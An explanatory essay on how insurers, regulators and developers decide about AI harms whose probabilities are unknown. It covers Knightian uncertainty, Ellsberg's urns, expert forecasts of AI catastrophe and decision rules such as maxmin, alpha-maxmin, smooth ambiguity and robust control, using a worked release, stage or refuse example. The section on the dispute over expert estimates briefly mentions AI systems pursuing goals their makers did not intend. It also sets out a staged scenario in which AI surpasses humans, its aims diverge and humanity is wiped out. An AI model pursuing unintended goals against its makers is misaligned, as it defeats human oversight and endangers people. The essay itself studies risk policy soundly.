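# How institutions decide about AI harms whose probability is unknown

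## AI harms without usable probabilities

Institutions that deal with danger usually work with probabilities. A car insurer estimates how many of its drivers will crash next year and sets premiums to match. A drug regulator counts the patients who suffered liver damage in a trial and weighs that against the drug's benefits. Many institutions must also make decisions about harms from artificial intelligence (AI) for which nobody can produce such figures. Insurers must decide whether to cover a company against its chatbot's mistakes. Governments must decide whether to restrict a model that might help somebody make a weapon. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, must decide whether to release a system that their own tests cannot show to be safe.

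Institutions cannot avoid deciding about these harms, because leaving things as they are is also a choice with consequences. They therefore use rules that don't require a precise probability. Some prepare for the worst case. Others charge extra for the uncertainty, decline the business, or require safeguards when nobody can rule out a danger. Still others look for a plan that does tolerably well in many scenarios, or wait for more evidence. Economists and decision theorists have argued about such rules for about a century and coined most of the terms used to describe them.

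### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

The American economist Frank Knight drew the basic distinction between risk and uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics, as with house fires. He called everything else "uncertainty", which he said arises because the situation is too nearly unique for anyone to form a group of similar instances.

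Knight cared whether probabilities could be measured because known probabilities let a business turn losses into fixed costs, provided the firm or the trade as a whole makes enough ventures. A merchant who knows that one cargo in a hundred sinks can treat the sunk cargoes as a running expense. Insurance rests on the same arithmetic. People who cite Knight tend to leave out his concession that, in a single isolated case, it makes no practical difference whether the odds are measurable, since the person deciding forms an estimate and acts on it either way. He added that sensible people seldom see their decisions as isolated unless their whole fortune or their life is at stake. An insurer with thousands of AI policies therefore has strong reasons to care whether it faces risk or uncertainty, while a government facing one possible catastrophe is closer to the isolated case.

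In *The General Theory of Employment* (1937), the British economist John Maynard Keynes called the prospect of a European war uncertain, along with the price of copper twenty years ahead. He wrote of such matters, "We simply do not know." Roulette was not uncertain in this sense, and even the weather was only moderately so. Keynes observed that practical people cope with uncertainty by assuming that the future will resemble the present, taking current prices and opinions to be correct, and copying what everybody else believes. He thought all of these habits were liable to collapse. People apply similar habits to AI when they infer safety from the absence of a catastrophe so far or from the market value of AI companies, or when they adopt the median answer of an expert survey.

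Later writers divided the cases further. In what they now call Knightian uncertainty, a decision-maker can name the possible outcomes but cannot defend any probability for them. In bounded uncertainty, which is milder, the decision-maker knows only that the probability lies within a range, such as 1% to 20%. A range from 1.99% to 2% can be treated as risk for practical purposes, while a range from 1% to 99% gives almost no information. Ignorance is worse than either, because the decision-maker cannot list the possible outcomes.

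### Ellsberg's two urns

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg showed that people treat unknown odds differently from known ones even when the stakes are identical. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. A person chooses which urn to draw from and wins $100 for drawing a red ball. Most people choose the urn with known contents, and most choose it again when the prize is for drawing a black ball instead.

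No assignment of probabilities can account for both choices. Preferring the known urn when betting on red implies that the chance of red in the unknown urn is below one half, and preferring it when betting on black implies the same about black. But those two chances must add up to one. A simple fear of the worst outcome does not explain the choices either, because the worst outcome with either urn is winning no prize.

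In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) described people who prefer known odds as acting conservatively without expecting the worst. They behave as though bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their own best estimates. He called uncertainty about the odds "ambiguity", a word that decision theorists now use for uncertainty that a range or set of probabilities can describe. Many later laboratory experiments have found the same preference, which became known as ambiguity aversion. But some of the people Ellsberg asked preferred the urn with unknown odds, and he thought them just as reasonable.

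Ellsberg was arguing against the statistician Leonard Savage, who had proved that anyone whose preferences obey a short list of axioms behaves as if maximising expected utility with a definite set of personal probabilities. Savage offered the axioms as rules that a rational person would want to follow. Ellsberg tried his urn problems on the leading theorists of the day, and some of them, including Savage, kept to their choices even after he had shown them that they conflicted with the axioms.

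This result alone does not justify caution by an insurer or a regulator, though, because Ellsberg's unknown urn is much simpler than AI harms. Everybody knows that the urn holds only two colours, that the worst draw costs nothing, and that its contents will not change between draws. With AI harms, the possible outcomes are not all known, the worst ones cause real losses, and the risks can change over time.

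### Why AI harms resist pricing

To price a policy, an insurer needs to know how often losses will come and how large they will be. The usual model writes total losses over a period as

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t),

where N(t) is the number of harmful events up to time t and each Z is the cost of one of them. If events arrive at an average of two a year and cost $5 million each on average, the insurer should expect to pay $10 million a year, and it sets premiums a little above that. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, start from this formula and ask what an analyst would have to know before using it for advanced AI.

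A new drug may damage the liver, but doctors understand liver damage, can detect it with a blood test and know roughly how harmful it is. They do not yet know how often the drug causes it at a given dose, but a trial can measure that. Carpenter and colleagues point out that medicine took more than a century to reach this point, by developing shared vocabularies, diagnostic tools and reporting systems. AI has a short record of losses and nothing comparable for collecting data on them.

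The record would also go out of date quickly. Claims from customers who used one generation of models are a poor guide to the next, and expert forecasters have misjudged how fast the models improve. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, domain experts and "superforecasters" (people with an outstanding record on geopolitical questions) gave probabilities for AI's scores on three standard tests and for a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%. Superforecasters gave a probability of 2.3% to the Olympiad gold, which AI systems reached in July 2025.

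One AI model serves many customers, so a single fault can cause many claims at once. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 of them, give or take 20, and a bill of about $100 million. If all 10,000 customers use the same model, and the 1% is the chance of a fault that triggers every claim, the average yearly bill is still $100 million. But the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the remaining year. Knight's remedy of grouping therefore no longer makes the yearly bill predictable.

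Correlated losses also make the probability of a claim harder to estimate. If claims are independent, one year of 10,000 policies provides 10,000 observations, enough to estimate a 1% annual claim rate to within about 0.2 percentage points. When a shared fault can trigger all the claims at once, the same year amounts to a single observation, and the insurer could go decades without learning whether the true rate was 0.5% or 3%.

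Finally, some harms are missing from the formula because nobody has thought of them. Carpenter and colleagues see this as the central difficulty, and a deeper one than Knight's, because it concerns which events to consider at all. It leads to what they call the "Lucretius problem," a term from the essayist Nassim Taleb for the tendency to believe that the worst thing on record is the worst that can happen. An insurer makes this mistake if it sets its reserves by the largest past loss.

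Carpenter and colleagues sort events into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that "God alone knows", and they propose a routine for moving events out of the last group. They model it on a US government programme that makes insurers estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks. One request specified a car bomb scattering radioactive caesium at a named street corner in Atlanta, at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, with the wind blowing to the north-east. For AI, an agency would write a catastrophe story in similar detail, and a community of underwriters would estimate its likelihood and cost. The agency would combine those estimates with whatever had happened in the meantime, publish the result, and begin the next story. Carpenter and colleagues want the storytellers and the underwriters to stay independent. They expect the exercise to calm people as well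 as alarm them, because a fully specified disaster often requires many unlikely steps.

The method would probably help with listing outcomes. It is much less clear that it would yield usable probabilities, because the Atlanta request asked insurers mainly for the size of their losses. Likelihood is harder to estimate, and the underwriters would have no more data on it than anyone else. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the method cannot remove deep ambiguity. At best, it turns ignorance into Knightian uncertainty or a range.

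Bronwyn Howell of the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, argues in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (2024) that the risk-management rules behind current AI regulation assume knowledge of outcomes that generative AI does not allow. She would accept that some harm is inevitable and concentrate on redress, with insurance as a better approach than controls imposed in advance. But insurers need much the same knowledge as regulators do, and some have responded to the lack of it by excluding AI from their policies.

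### The dispute over expert estimates

Where records fail, one can still ask people who know the subject. The newest expert figures are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers a survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public between 19 May and 10 June 2026. One question concerned an event caused by AI that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert put it at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the median member of the public at 35%. Another concerned a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts' answers to that depended on how fast AI improves:

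| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | by 2030 | by 2050 | by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Other estimates are far from these. In September 2026 the head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade (CBS News 2026, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). In *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), the journalist Amanda Shendruk objected that no data supported the number and that the percentage lends scientific authority to a hunch. Estimates also depend on who answers. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After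 a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event answered an adapted version of the question, and the median answer was between 40% and 60%. People who choose to attend an event on the subject are presumably more worried than most.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that no such number should guide public policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they examine the ways a forecaster might justify a probability to a sceptic. The forecaster could point to past cases of the same kind, as car insurers do, but there are none for human extinction by AI. The forecaster could also use a well-tested theory. Astronomers can estimate the danger from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that connects the two. Nobody has such a theory of technological progress and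 its governance. Forecasters must therefore rely on judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster's estimate was 0.38%.

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't settle whether to believe their estimates of rare dangers. One forecaster always knows the true probability. Another is just as accurate except that they never go below 1%, and so overstate every very rare danger. If the two answer different sets of questions, it takes between a hundred million and a trillion forecasts, depending on the scoring rule, before the first can be expected to score better. If they answered the same questions, about a hundred thousand would be enough. The argument still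 holds, because no human forecaster has answered that many.

The limited evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor on this point. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's check, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved, and participants' accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term danger. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates run too high, because people who believe in AI's power go into AI research and because common scoring rules penalize a forecast of zero very heavily. The evidence supports this argument less well, since the superforecasters, who gave the lowest figures for extinction, also underestimated AI progress the most. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that pooling forecasts helps, too. It did help on the resolved questions, although the pooled forecasts still did not beat a simple extrapolation of trends.

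The Forecasting Research Institute noted in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) that human estimates "vary wildly", and it has since launched a dashboard on which several leading AI models forecast catastrophic events. The models are now nearly as accurate as superforecasters, but people can measure that accuracy only on questions whose outcomes become known, so the objection about rare events applies equally to them.

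Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor within weeks in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024). He argues that governments have long regulated dangers they could not quantify, such as pandemics and climate change, and that waiting for precision would be reckless. He also argues that the estimates are better supported than critics think. A forecaster can split extinction into stages (AI surpasses human abilities, its aims diverge from ours, the more capable party wipes out the less capable one) and look for precedents for each. Machines already beat people at many narrow tasks, AI systems have pursued goals that their makers did not intend, and humans have driven many other species extinct. The forecaster then multiplies the probabilities of the stages.

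Multiplying the probabilities also compounds the uncertainty. If each of the three stages could have a probability anywhere from 10% to 50%, the product ranges from 0.1% to 12.5%, a more than hundredfold spread that is not far from the one among the tournament's experts. Tokson's method gives a reason to take the danger seriously, but it does not give a number. He also relies on a survey in which, he writes, a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or its equivalent at 10% or more, which overstates the result. According to the *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which ran the 2023 survey, researchers answered four versions of the question, and the median reached 10% on only one of them and was about 5% on the others.

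The two sides agree on more than their exchange suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that there are unknown unknowns, but they object to using made-up precision to justify heavy restrictions, such as limits on the open release of models. Tokson accepts that the figures are rough. But when figures are this rough, Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people, while Tokson puts it on whoever wants to wait. Many AI researchers seem to side with Tokson on this point. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the researchers questioned wanted frontier development to slow down or stop.

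A decision can imply a probability of harm even when the people deciding have no grounds for one. The economist Milton Friedman, following Savage, rejected Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty on the ground that we may treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event". On this view, a regulator who permits a product has in effect judged the danger small enough, whether or not a figure appears in the file. This often works as a description of choices, apart from Ellsberg's cases, but it is less useful as advice. The philosopher Jon Elster remarked that one could get a political scientist to state the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but that nobody would dream of acting on the answer.

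### A running example: release, stage or refuse

The rules can be compared by applying them to the same small example. A developer has finished an AI system that is either safe or dangerous, and nobody can tell which. It can release the system now, release it in stages with safeguards, or refuse to release it. The table gives the net benefit to society in billions of dollars.

| Option | If the system is safe | If it is dangerous |
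|---|---|---|
| Release now | +100 | −1,000 |
| Staged release with safeguards | +70 | −200 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

The safeguards cost 30 if the system turns out to be safe and save 800 if it turns out to be dangerous. The developer and its regulator know only that the probability of danger, p, lies within a range, which is 1% to 20% in the narrow version of the example and 1% to 40% in the wide version. This is a relatively easy case of bounded uncertainty because both outcomes are identified and have assigned values. People making real decisions about AI often have less information.

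If p were known, the choice would be easy. Releasing now is worth 100 − 1,100p on average, staged release is worth 70 − 270p, and refusing is worth nothing. Immediate release is therefore best when p is below about 3.6%, staged release when p is between about 3.6% and 25.9%, and refusal when p is higher. Friedman would correctly say that a developer who chooses staged release is acting as if p were between 3.6% and 25.9%, but this doesn't help the developer choose.

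In the narrow range, staged release is better than refusal at every value of p, so the only remaining choice is between staged and immediate release. At the bottom of that range, where p is 1%, immediate release is worth 89 and staged release 67.3. In the wide range, any of the three options could be best, because each is best for some value of p that nobody can exclude.

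## Maxmin expected utility: choosing by the least favourable probability

In the wide range of the running example, each of the three options is best for some probability that nobody can exclude. Maxmin expected utility still gives an answer, because it judges each option at the probability least favourable to it. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) worked out the rule's foundations in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, which appeared in a journal in 1989.

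Whoever uses the rule starts by writing down the set of probabilities, meaning every estimate that they cannot exclude. They compute each option's expected value under every probability in the set and keep only the lowest figure for each option. Then they pick the option whose lowest figure is highest. As a formula, the value of an option f is

V(f) = min E_P[u(f)], over every P in C,

where C is the set of probabilities, u(f) is the utility of whatever outcome f leads to, and E_P is the average under the probability P. If C holds a single probability, this is ordinary expected utility. If C holds every probability from 0 to 1, the lowest average is simply the worst outcome, and the rule turns into maximin, which ignores probabilities altogether.

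The rule reproduces the choices that most people make with Ellsberg's urns. Suppose somebody thinks the unknown urn holds between 30 and 70 red balls out of 100. A $100 bet on red is worth $30 at its lowest, when there are 30 red balls. A bet on black is also worth $30 at its lowest, when there are 70. Either bet would be worth $50 with the known urn. The rule produces this pattern because it uses a different probability of red for each bet.

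### What the axioms require

Gilboa and Schmeidler listed conditions on a person's choices and proved that anyone who meets them chooses as if by the formula, with some utility function and some set of probabilities. Most of the conditions come from ordinary expected utility theory, but two set this theory apart. The ordinary ones require, for example, that the person can rank any two options and never ranks one below another when it does at least as well whatever happens.

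The uncertainty aversion axiom requires that if a person is indifferent between two options, a mixture of the two is at least as good to them as either. The person above is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black from the unknown urn, and values each bet at $30. If a fair coin tossed after the draw decides which bet counts, the chance of winning is one half whatever the urn contains, so the mixture is worth $50 to them.

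Certainty-independence weakens a condition of ordinary expected utility, which holds that mixing two options with the same third option never changes their order. Suppose a person values a bet on red and a bet on black equally, and each is mixed half and half with a bet on black. The first mixture is the hedge just described, while the second is still a bet on black, with the same unknown probability of winning. A person who dislikes ambiguity will prefer the hedge, which violates the ordinary condition. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore keep the condition only where the third option is the same in every state of the world, because such an option cannot serve as a hedge. In the running example, the developer's ranking must not change if a coin toss might replace whichever option it picks with a fixed payment of $10 billion.

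The theorem derives a set of probabilities from the choices of a person whose preferences satisfy the axioms, and the set is unique provided the person isn't indifferent between everything. An institution facing a new AI system has no settled choices from which to derive a set, so it has to write the set down first, and the axioms don't specify what belongs in it. Gilboa and Schmeidler mention a second reading, in which the set contains the possible distributions in a statistical problem. That reading links their result to the minimax rule that the statistician Abraham Wald recommended in 1950 for cases where the prior probabilities are unknown or do not exist.

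### The running example, and the number that decides it

Treat the dollar figures as utilities. Every option other than refusal gets worse as the probability of danger rises, so the least favourable probability is always the top of the range. The lowest values, in billions of dollars, are:

| Option | Range 1% to 20% | Range 1% to 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | −120 | −340 |
| Staged release with safeguards | 16 | −38 |
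| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

The developer chooses staged release for the narrow range and refusal for the wide one. It chooses as if the top of the range were the known probability, so its choice still changes at about 3.6% and 25.9%. The bottom of the range has no influence. A developer who can say only that the danger is between 1% and 40% makes the same choice as one who is sure that it is between 39% and 40%. A small change in the top of the range near 25.9% can switch the choice from staged release to refusal, because staged release is worth 2.5 with a top of 25% and −2.9 with a top of 27%.

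Maxmin expected utility is awkward to apply because it relies on the highest probability of harm in the range, which is usually the one with the least support. That number depends on how many of the most worried forecasters the institution includes. A quarter of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament put the probability of extinction at 12% or more, and the rule gives no way to decide which of those estimates to include. Oddly, evidence that the danger is probably small changes nothing unless it rules out the high estimates.

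The rule does have advantages. An institution only has to judge whether it can exclude probabilities above 26%, which it may be able to do even though nobody knows the probability itself. The rule also makes the figure behind the decision explicit, so critics can dispute it. That seems better than reaching the same decision by a vague appeal to caution, but only if the institution fixes its standard for excluding estimates before it sees which decision follows.

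### Softer versions

One way to reduce the power of the top estimate is to count the best case as well. Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen (2024), in *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst*, trace the idea back at least to the economist Leonid Hurwicz in 1951. In its modern form, alpha-maxmin, the value of an option is

V(f) = α × (lowest expected value) + (1 − α) × (highest expected value),

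with α between 0 and 1. Pure maxmin is the case α = 1. In the wide range, staged release has a lowest value of −38 and a highest of 67.3, so with α at one half it is worth about 14.7. Immediate release is worth −125.5, and staged release therefore wins. It goes on winning for any α between about 0.07 and 0.64.

The institution has to choose α, and no evidence about AI is relevant to that choice. In this example, choosing α amounts to choosing a probability, because setting it at one half gives the same values as believing that the probability of danger is 20.5%, the middle of the range. Bardier and colleagues start with a more modest criterion, which ranks one option above another only if it does at least as well in both the worst case and the best case. In the narrow range, staged release ranks above refusal, but staged and immediate release can't be ranked against each other. In the wide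 range, no pair can be ranked. They prove that a natural way of completing this partial ranking leads to alpha-maxmin. So α is needed only where the worst-case and best-case comparisons disagree, and an institution could say openly that its board or minister made a policy choice at that point.

A different complaint is that the set of probabilities does two jobs. As Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025), in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*, explain, a large set can mean that the decision-maker has little information or that the decision-maker is very cautious. When a regulator works with a range up to 40%, outsiders can't tell which. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, separate the two with the formula

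V(f) = E_μ[ φ( E_π[u(f)] ) ].

Here the decision-maker computes the option's expected utility under each probability estimate π, applies the function φ to each result, and averages the transformed figures using weights μ, which express how much they believe each estimate. If φ is a straight line, the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility with one averaged probability. If φ bends downwards, bad results count for more than good ones, and the more it bends, the more the decision-maker dislikes ambiguity.

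Suppose one group of experts puts the danger at 1% and another at 40%, and a regulator gives the first group three times the weight of the second. Staged release is worth 67.3 if the first group is right and −38 if the second is. Klibanoff and colleagues show that constant ambiguity aversion takes the form φ(x) = −(1/a)e^(−ax), where a larger a means more aversion. Turning the results back into billions of dollars gives:

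| Ambiguity aversion a | Value of staged release | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.0 | Staged release |
| 0.01 | 29.0 | Staged release |
| 0.05 | −10.6 | Refuse |
| Without limit | −38 | Refuse |

Immediate release is never the best choice, since it is worth −18 even with no ambiguity aversion. The last row shows the maxmin answer, which the smooth model approaches as ambiguity aversion grows. The regulator's beliefs are the same in every row, so two officials who disagree can tell whether they differ about the experts or about how cautious to be.

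The drawback of the smooth model is that somebody has to supply the weights. Klibanoff and colleagues have in mind a manager who hears different probabilities from different experts and has some view of each expert's credibility, or a climate policymaker whose model needs uncertain inputs. But weights also give the regulator a single averaged probability, here 10.75%, and Knight's followers would say that nobody can defend such a number. A reasonable reply is that a guess about which expert to trust deserves more caution than a lottery with the same odds. The smooth model therefore suits ambiguity in which people can at least compare the sources of their estimates. The economist Larry Epstein raised another objection in 2010, using new thought experiments in Ellsberg's style, and the model's inventors answered in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* that it handles them without difficulty.

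The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent started from engineering, where designers of control systems want a machine to work even if their model of it is slightly wrong. In *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (2004), by Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, the decision-maker has one reference model P and imagines an opponent who may replace it with a worse model Q, at a cost that grows with the distance between them:

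V(f) = min { E_Q[u(f)] + θ × R(Q, P) }, over every model Q.

R is relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and θ is the penalty on the opponent per unit of distance. A high θ means that the decision-maker trusts the reference model. At a reference probability of 10%, staged release is worth 43. If θ is 200, the opponent raises the probability of danger to 30%, and staged release is worth 19.7 after the penalty is added back. If θ is 100, the opponent raises the probability to 62%, and staged release is worth −17 after the same adjustment, so refusal is the better choice.

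Plain maxmin belongs to the same family because, as Bariletto and colleagues point out, a penalty of zero inside a set of probabilities and infinity outside it gives the Gilboa–Schmeidler formula. The multiple-probability approach doesn't specify where the set comes from, and Hansen and colleagues see the reference model as a practical answer. One can draw a boundary at some distance from the reference model and treat every probability inside it as possible.

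To use this method, an institution needs a fully specified reference model and a defensible θ. Economists can limit the choice of θ by asking which alternative models could not be distinguished from the reference model with a finite run of data. A central bank can do this with decades of inflation figures, but a developer with a new kind of AI system has few figures, so the data rule out very little, and it also lacks a reference model. Relative entropy is infinite for any model that gives a positive probability to an event the reference model treats as impossible, so the imagined opponent can never choose a model containing a harm that the reference model leaves out.

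Hansen and Sargent (2023), in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, distinguish not knowing how to weigh several models from suspecting that all of them are wrong. The experts who say 1% and 40% give a regulator the first kind of doubt. If both groups reason from the behaviour of present systems and the next system works differently, the regulator has the second kind, and a better way of weighing the experts will not remove it.

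### When new information upsets the plan

Institutions usually release a system, learn something and decide again. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that ambiguity-averse rules fail in such repeated decisions, and that anyone who treats Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would call absurd.

Their examples use an urn of 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the other 80 are red or yellow in unknown proportion. A winning bet pays $10. Under maxmin, a bet on red or yellow is worth $6.67, because those colours are two thirds of the urn. A bet on black or yellow is worth $3.33, because there may be no yellow balls. So someone following maxmin prefers the bet on red or yellow.

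Suppose only the timing changes, so that the person hears whether the ball is yellow before choosing between red and black. Yellow still pays in any case, and the person plans to choose red. If the ball is not yellow, the chance of black ranges from one third, if all 80 uncertain balls are red, to certainty, if none of them is. The lowest value of betting on red has therefore fallen to zero, while that of betting on black is $3.33. The person abandons the plan and switches to black, even though nothing surprising has happened.

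Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider the possible reactions. A person who does not foresee the switch might pay a small fee for the chance to bet on red or yellow, then end up with black or yellow, which was available for free. A person who does foresee it would pay not to hear whether the ball is yellow. A person who sticks to the original plan avoids both problems but lets money already spent affect later choices. Suppose a bet pays on yellow only if the person has bought that right beforehand. At a price of $3 they buy it and later bet on red, while at $4 they don't buy it and later bet on black. Yet once they know that the ball is not yellow, they face the same choice in both cases.

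Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff propose letting people revise their set of probabilities in whatever way keeps them following their original plan. Here that means discarding every composition with fewer than 20 red balls. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that this changes beliefs to suit the plan, when only evidence should change them. An AI regulator that revised its probabilities this way would have trouble justifying its decision in court.

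The best-known repair restricts the set of probabilities from the start. In *Recursive multiple-priors*, Epstein and Schneider (2003) prove that a maxmin decision-maker who updates every probability in the set by Bayes' rule keeps to their plans if and only if the set is "rectangular". A set is rectangular if it always contains the result of combining one member's probability for the first piece of news with another member's probabilities for what follows that news.

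The urn fails the test when the first news is whether the ball is yellow. If the urn has no red balls, the chance of "not yellow" is one third. If it has no yellow balls, the chance of black given "not yellow" is also one third. Multiplying the two gives black a probability of one ninth, although it is known to be one third. If the first news is instead whether the ball is black, the same set of probabilities passes the test and the original plan still holds. So whether the rule is consistent depends on the order in which facts arrive.

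One can always enlarge a set until it is rectangular, but this may create a serious problem. In this urn, the enlarged set would include the possibility that every ball is black. The bet on red or yellow would be worth nothing, although its odds were known to be two in three, and the original preference would reverse. Epstein and Schneider found the same reversal in their own version of the urn and accepted that consistency over time is problematic in some settings. Al-Najjar and Weinstein go further and say that a theory of rational choice should not be restricted to the sequences of information on which it works.

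Rectangularity fits better where people form their beliefs one step at a time. If a release has three stages, and the chance of a serious failure at each is between 1% and 5% whatever happened earlier, the set of probabilities is rectangular and the chance of at least one failure is between about 3% and 14%. A regulator could plan with this set and have no reason to abandon the plan later, as long as the stages come in the expected order. The plan would not allow for other kinds of information, such as an unexpected leak or an accident at another company. *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko, 2022) derives a similar condition for the smooth model. The sets that Hansen and Sargent's method draws around a reference model are generally not rectangular. Their approach ensures only that decision-makers will carry out the plan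 they chose, although their ranking of the plans they rejected may change.

Sujoy Mukerji, who had helped develop the smooth model, replied to the critics in *Foundations of ambiguity and economic modeling* (2009). He argued that many of their points do not apply to the newer models, and that Ellsberg's urns are a poor guide to why sensible people might avoid ambiguity. In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein granted that the standard approach has no account of what makes a belief reasonable or how people should form one. This gap matters a good deal for AI, because the consistent plans that a single probability guarantees are of little use if the probability has no basis.

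How much the criticism should worry an institution depends on its options. It causes no trouble in the running example, because every option there does worse as the danger rises. The top of the range is therefore the least favourable probability for every plan, before and after any test of known accuracy, and the developer acts throughout as if it believed that figure. Reversals require a hedge, meaning an option that gains from what hurts another. An insurer whose policies offset one another has such a hedge, and news that settles one line of business can remove the protection it gave another.

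Al-Najjar and Weinstein also offer their own explanation of why people avoid unknown odds. In ordinary life, whoever offers a bet often knows more than the person taking it, or can influence the result, and people remain suspicious in laboratory experiments even though they have no reason to be. On this view, caution is sensible when the other side is better informed, and economists should study it as a game between the two parties, without assuming that people prefer known odds for their own sake. Regulators and insurers usually do know less than the AI developers they deal with. But suspicion and a dislike of ambiguity have different implications for dangers that not even the developer understands. No one is better informed about those dangers, so only a dislike of ambiguity itself would justify extra caution.

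## Worst-case rules in regulation and what justifies them

If a dislike of ambiguity justifies extra caution, a public authority still has to decide how much. The most cautious answer is maximin, which ignores probabilities and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the running example, only refusal carries no possible loss, so a regulator who follows maximin refuses the system, and would still refuse it if the possible benefit were a thousand times larger. Hardly anybody defends maximin as a general rule for governments, so the debate is mostly about when it makes sense.

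### Rawls's conditions and Gardiner's core principle

The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known answer in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He argued that people choosing principles of justice without knowing their own place in society would choose by maximin. He thought the rule plausible only when the person choosing has no reliable probabilities, cares very little, if at all, about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and could face outcomes they can hardly accept under the other options. Rawls thought these conditions worked best in combination, and he called maximin a rule of thumb for special circumstances.

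The philosopher Stephen Gardiner applied Rawls's conditions to environmental policy in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He starts with a choice between two gambles, one that pays $100 or gets you shot and another that pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, risking being shot for an extra $50 seems foolhardy. Gardiner concludes that governments should take precautions against disaster when all of Rawls's conditions hold. He thinks they hold for climate change because nobody can give reliable odds for its worst effects, those effects may be catastrophic, and the world economy can manage the cost of stabilising emissions.

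Gardiner also requires that the threats be realistic, since otherwise a government would have to guard against anything that somebody could imagine. But calling a threat unrealistic is a rough judgement of its probability, so his rule does use probabilities when officials decide which outcomes to consider. Much of the disagreement about AI is over that decision. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, said in a 2025 debate, Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, that he had not seen persuasive evidence of how AI would cause human extinction, although he took the risks of catastrophic cyberattacks and biological weapons more seriously. Somebody who shares this view and somebody who rejects it could both follow Gardiner's rule and support opposite policies.

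*There is no core to precaution* (2009) raises a more basic objection to *A Core Precautionary Principle*. It disputes Gardiner's claim that his principle matches common intuitions about precaution, and argues that a handful of practices from navigation match them better. Nobody can rank those practices from weak to strong, so on this view it makes little sense to place Gardiner's principle in the middle of such a scale.

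### Four objections

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a long-standing critic of precautionary rules, has weighed four objections to the case for maximin. The first is that it is trivial, because a country that can remove a possible catastrophe for almost nothing should obviously do so, with no need for philosophy. Sunstein largely accepts this, but he observes that real policies are seldom so cheap and that following maximin on climate change would mean much higher energy prices and probably more poverty. Defenders of maximin must therefore justify it even when it is expensive, which means giving up Rawls's condition about gains.

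Daniel Steel argues in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that Gardiner's conditions make the decision so easy that several rules which usually conflict with maximin agree with it. Cases that meet those conditions therefore give little indication of which rule to follow when precautions are costly, as they often are for AI.

Economists have long objected that maximin assumes infinite risk aversion. Suppose one option has a 99.9999% chance of great wealth and a 0.0001% chance of a terrible outcome, while another has a 60% chance of a very bad outcome and a 40% chance of an outcome just short of terrible. Maximin favours the second option, which seems absurd. Sunstein replies that the example depends on knowing the probabilities, which nobody does under Knightian uncertainty. He concedes that the objection does apply under bounded uncertainty. If officials know that the chance of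 disaster lies between 0.02% and 0.05%, an unqualified maximin rule could still oblige them to eliminate that risk at great expense. Maxmin expected utility avoids this because it does not treat the disaster as certain.

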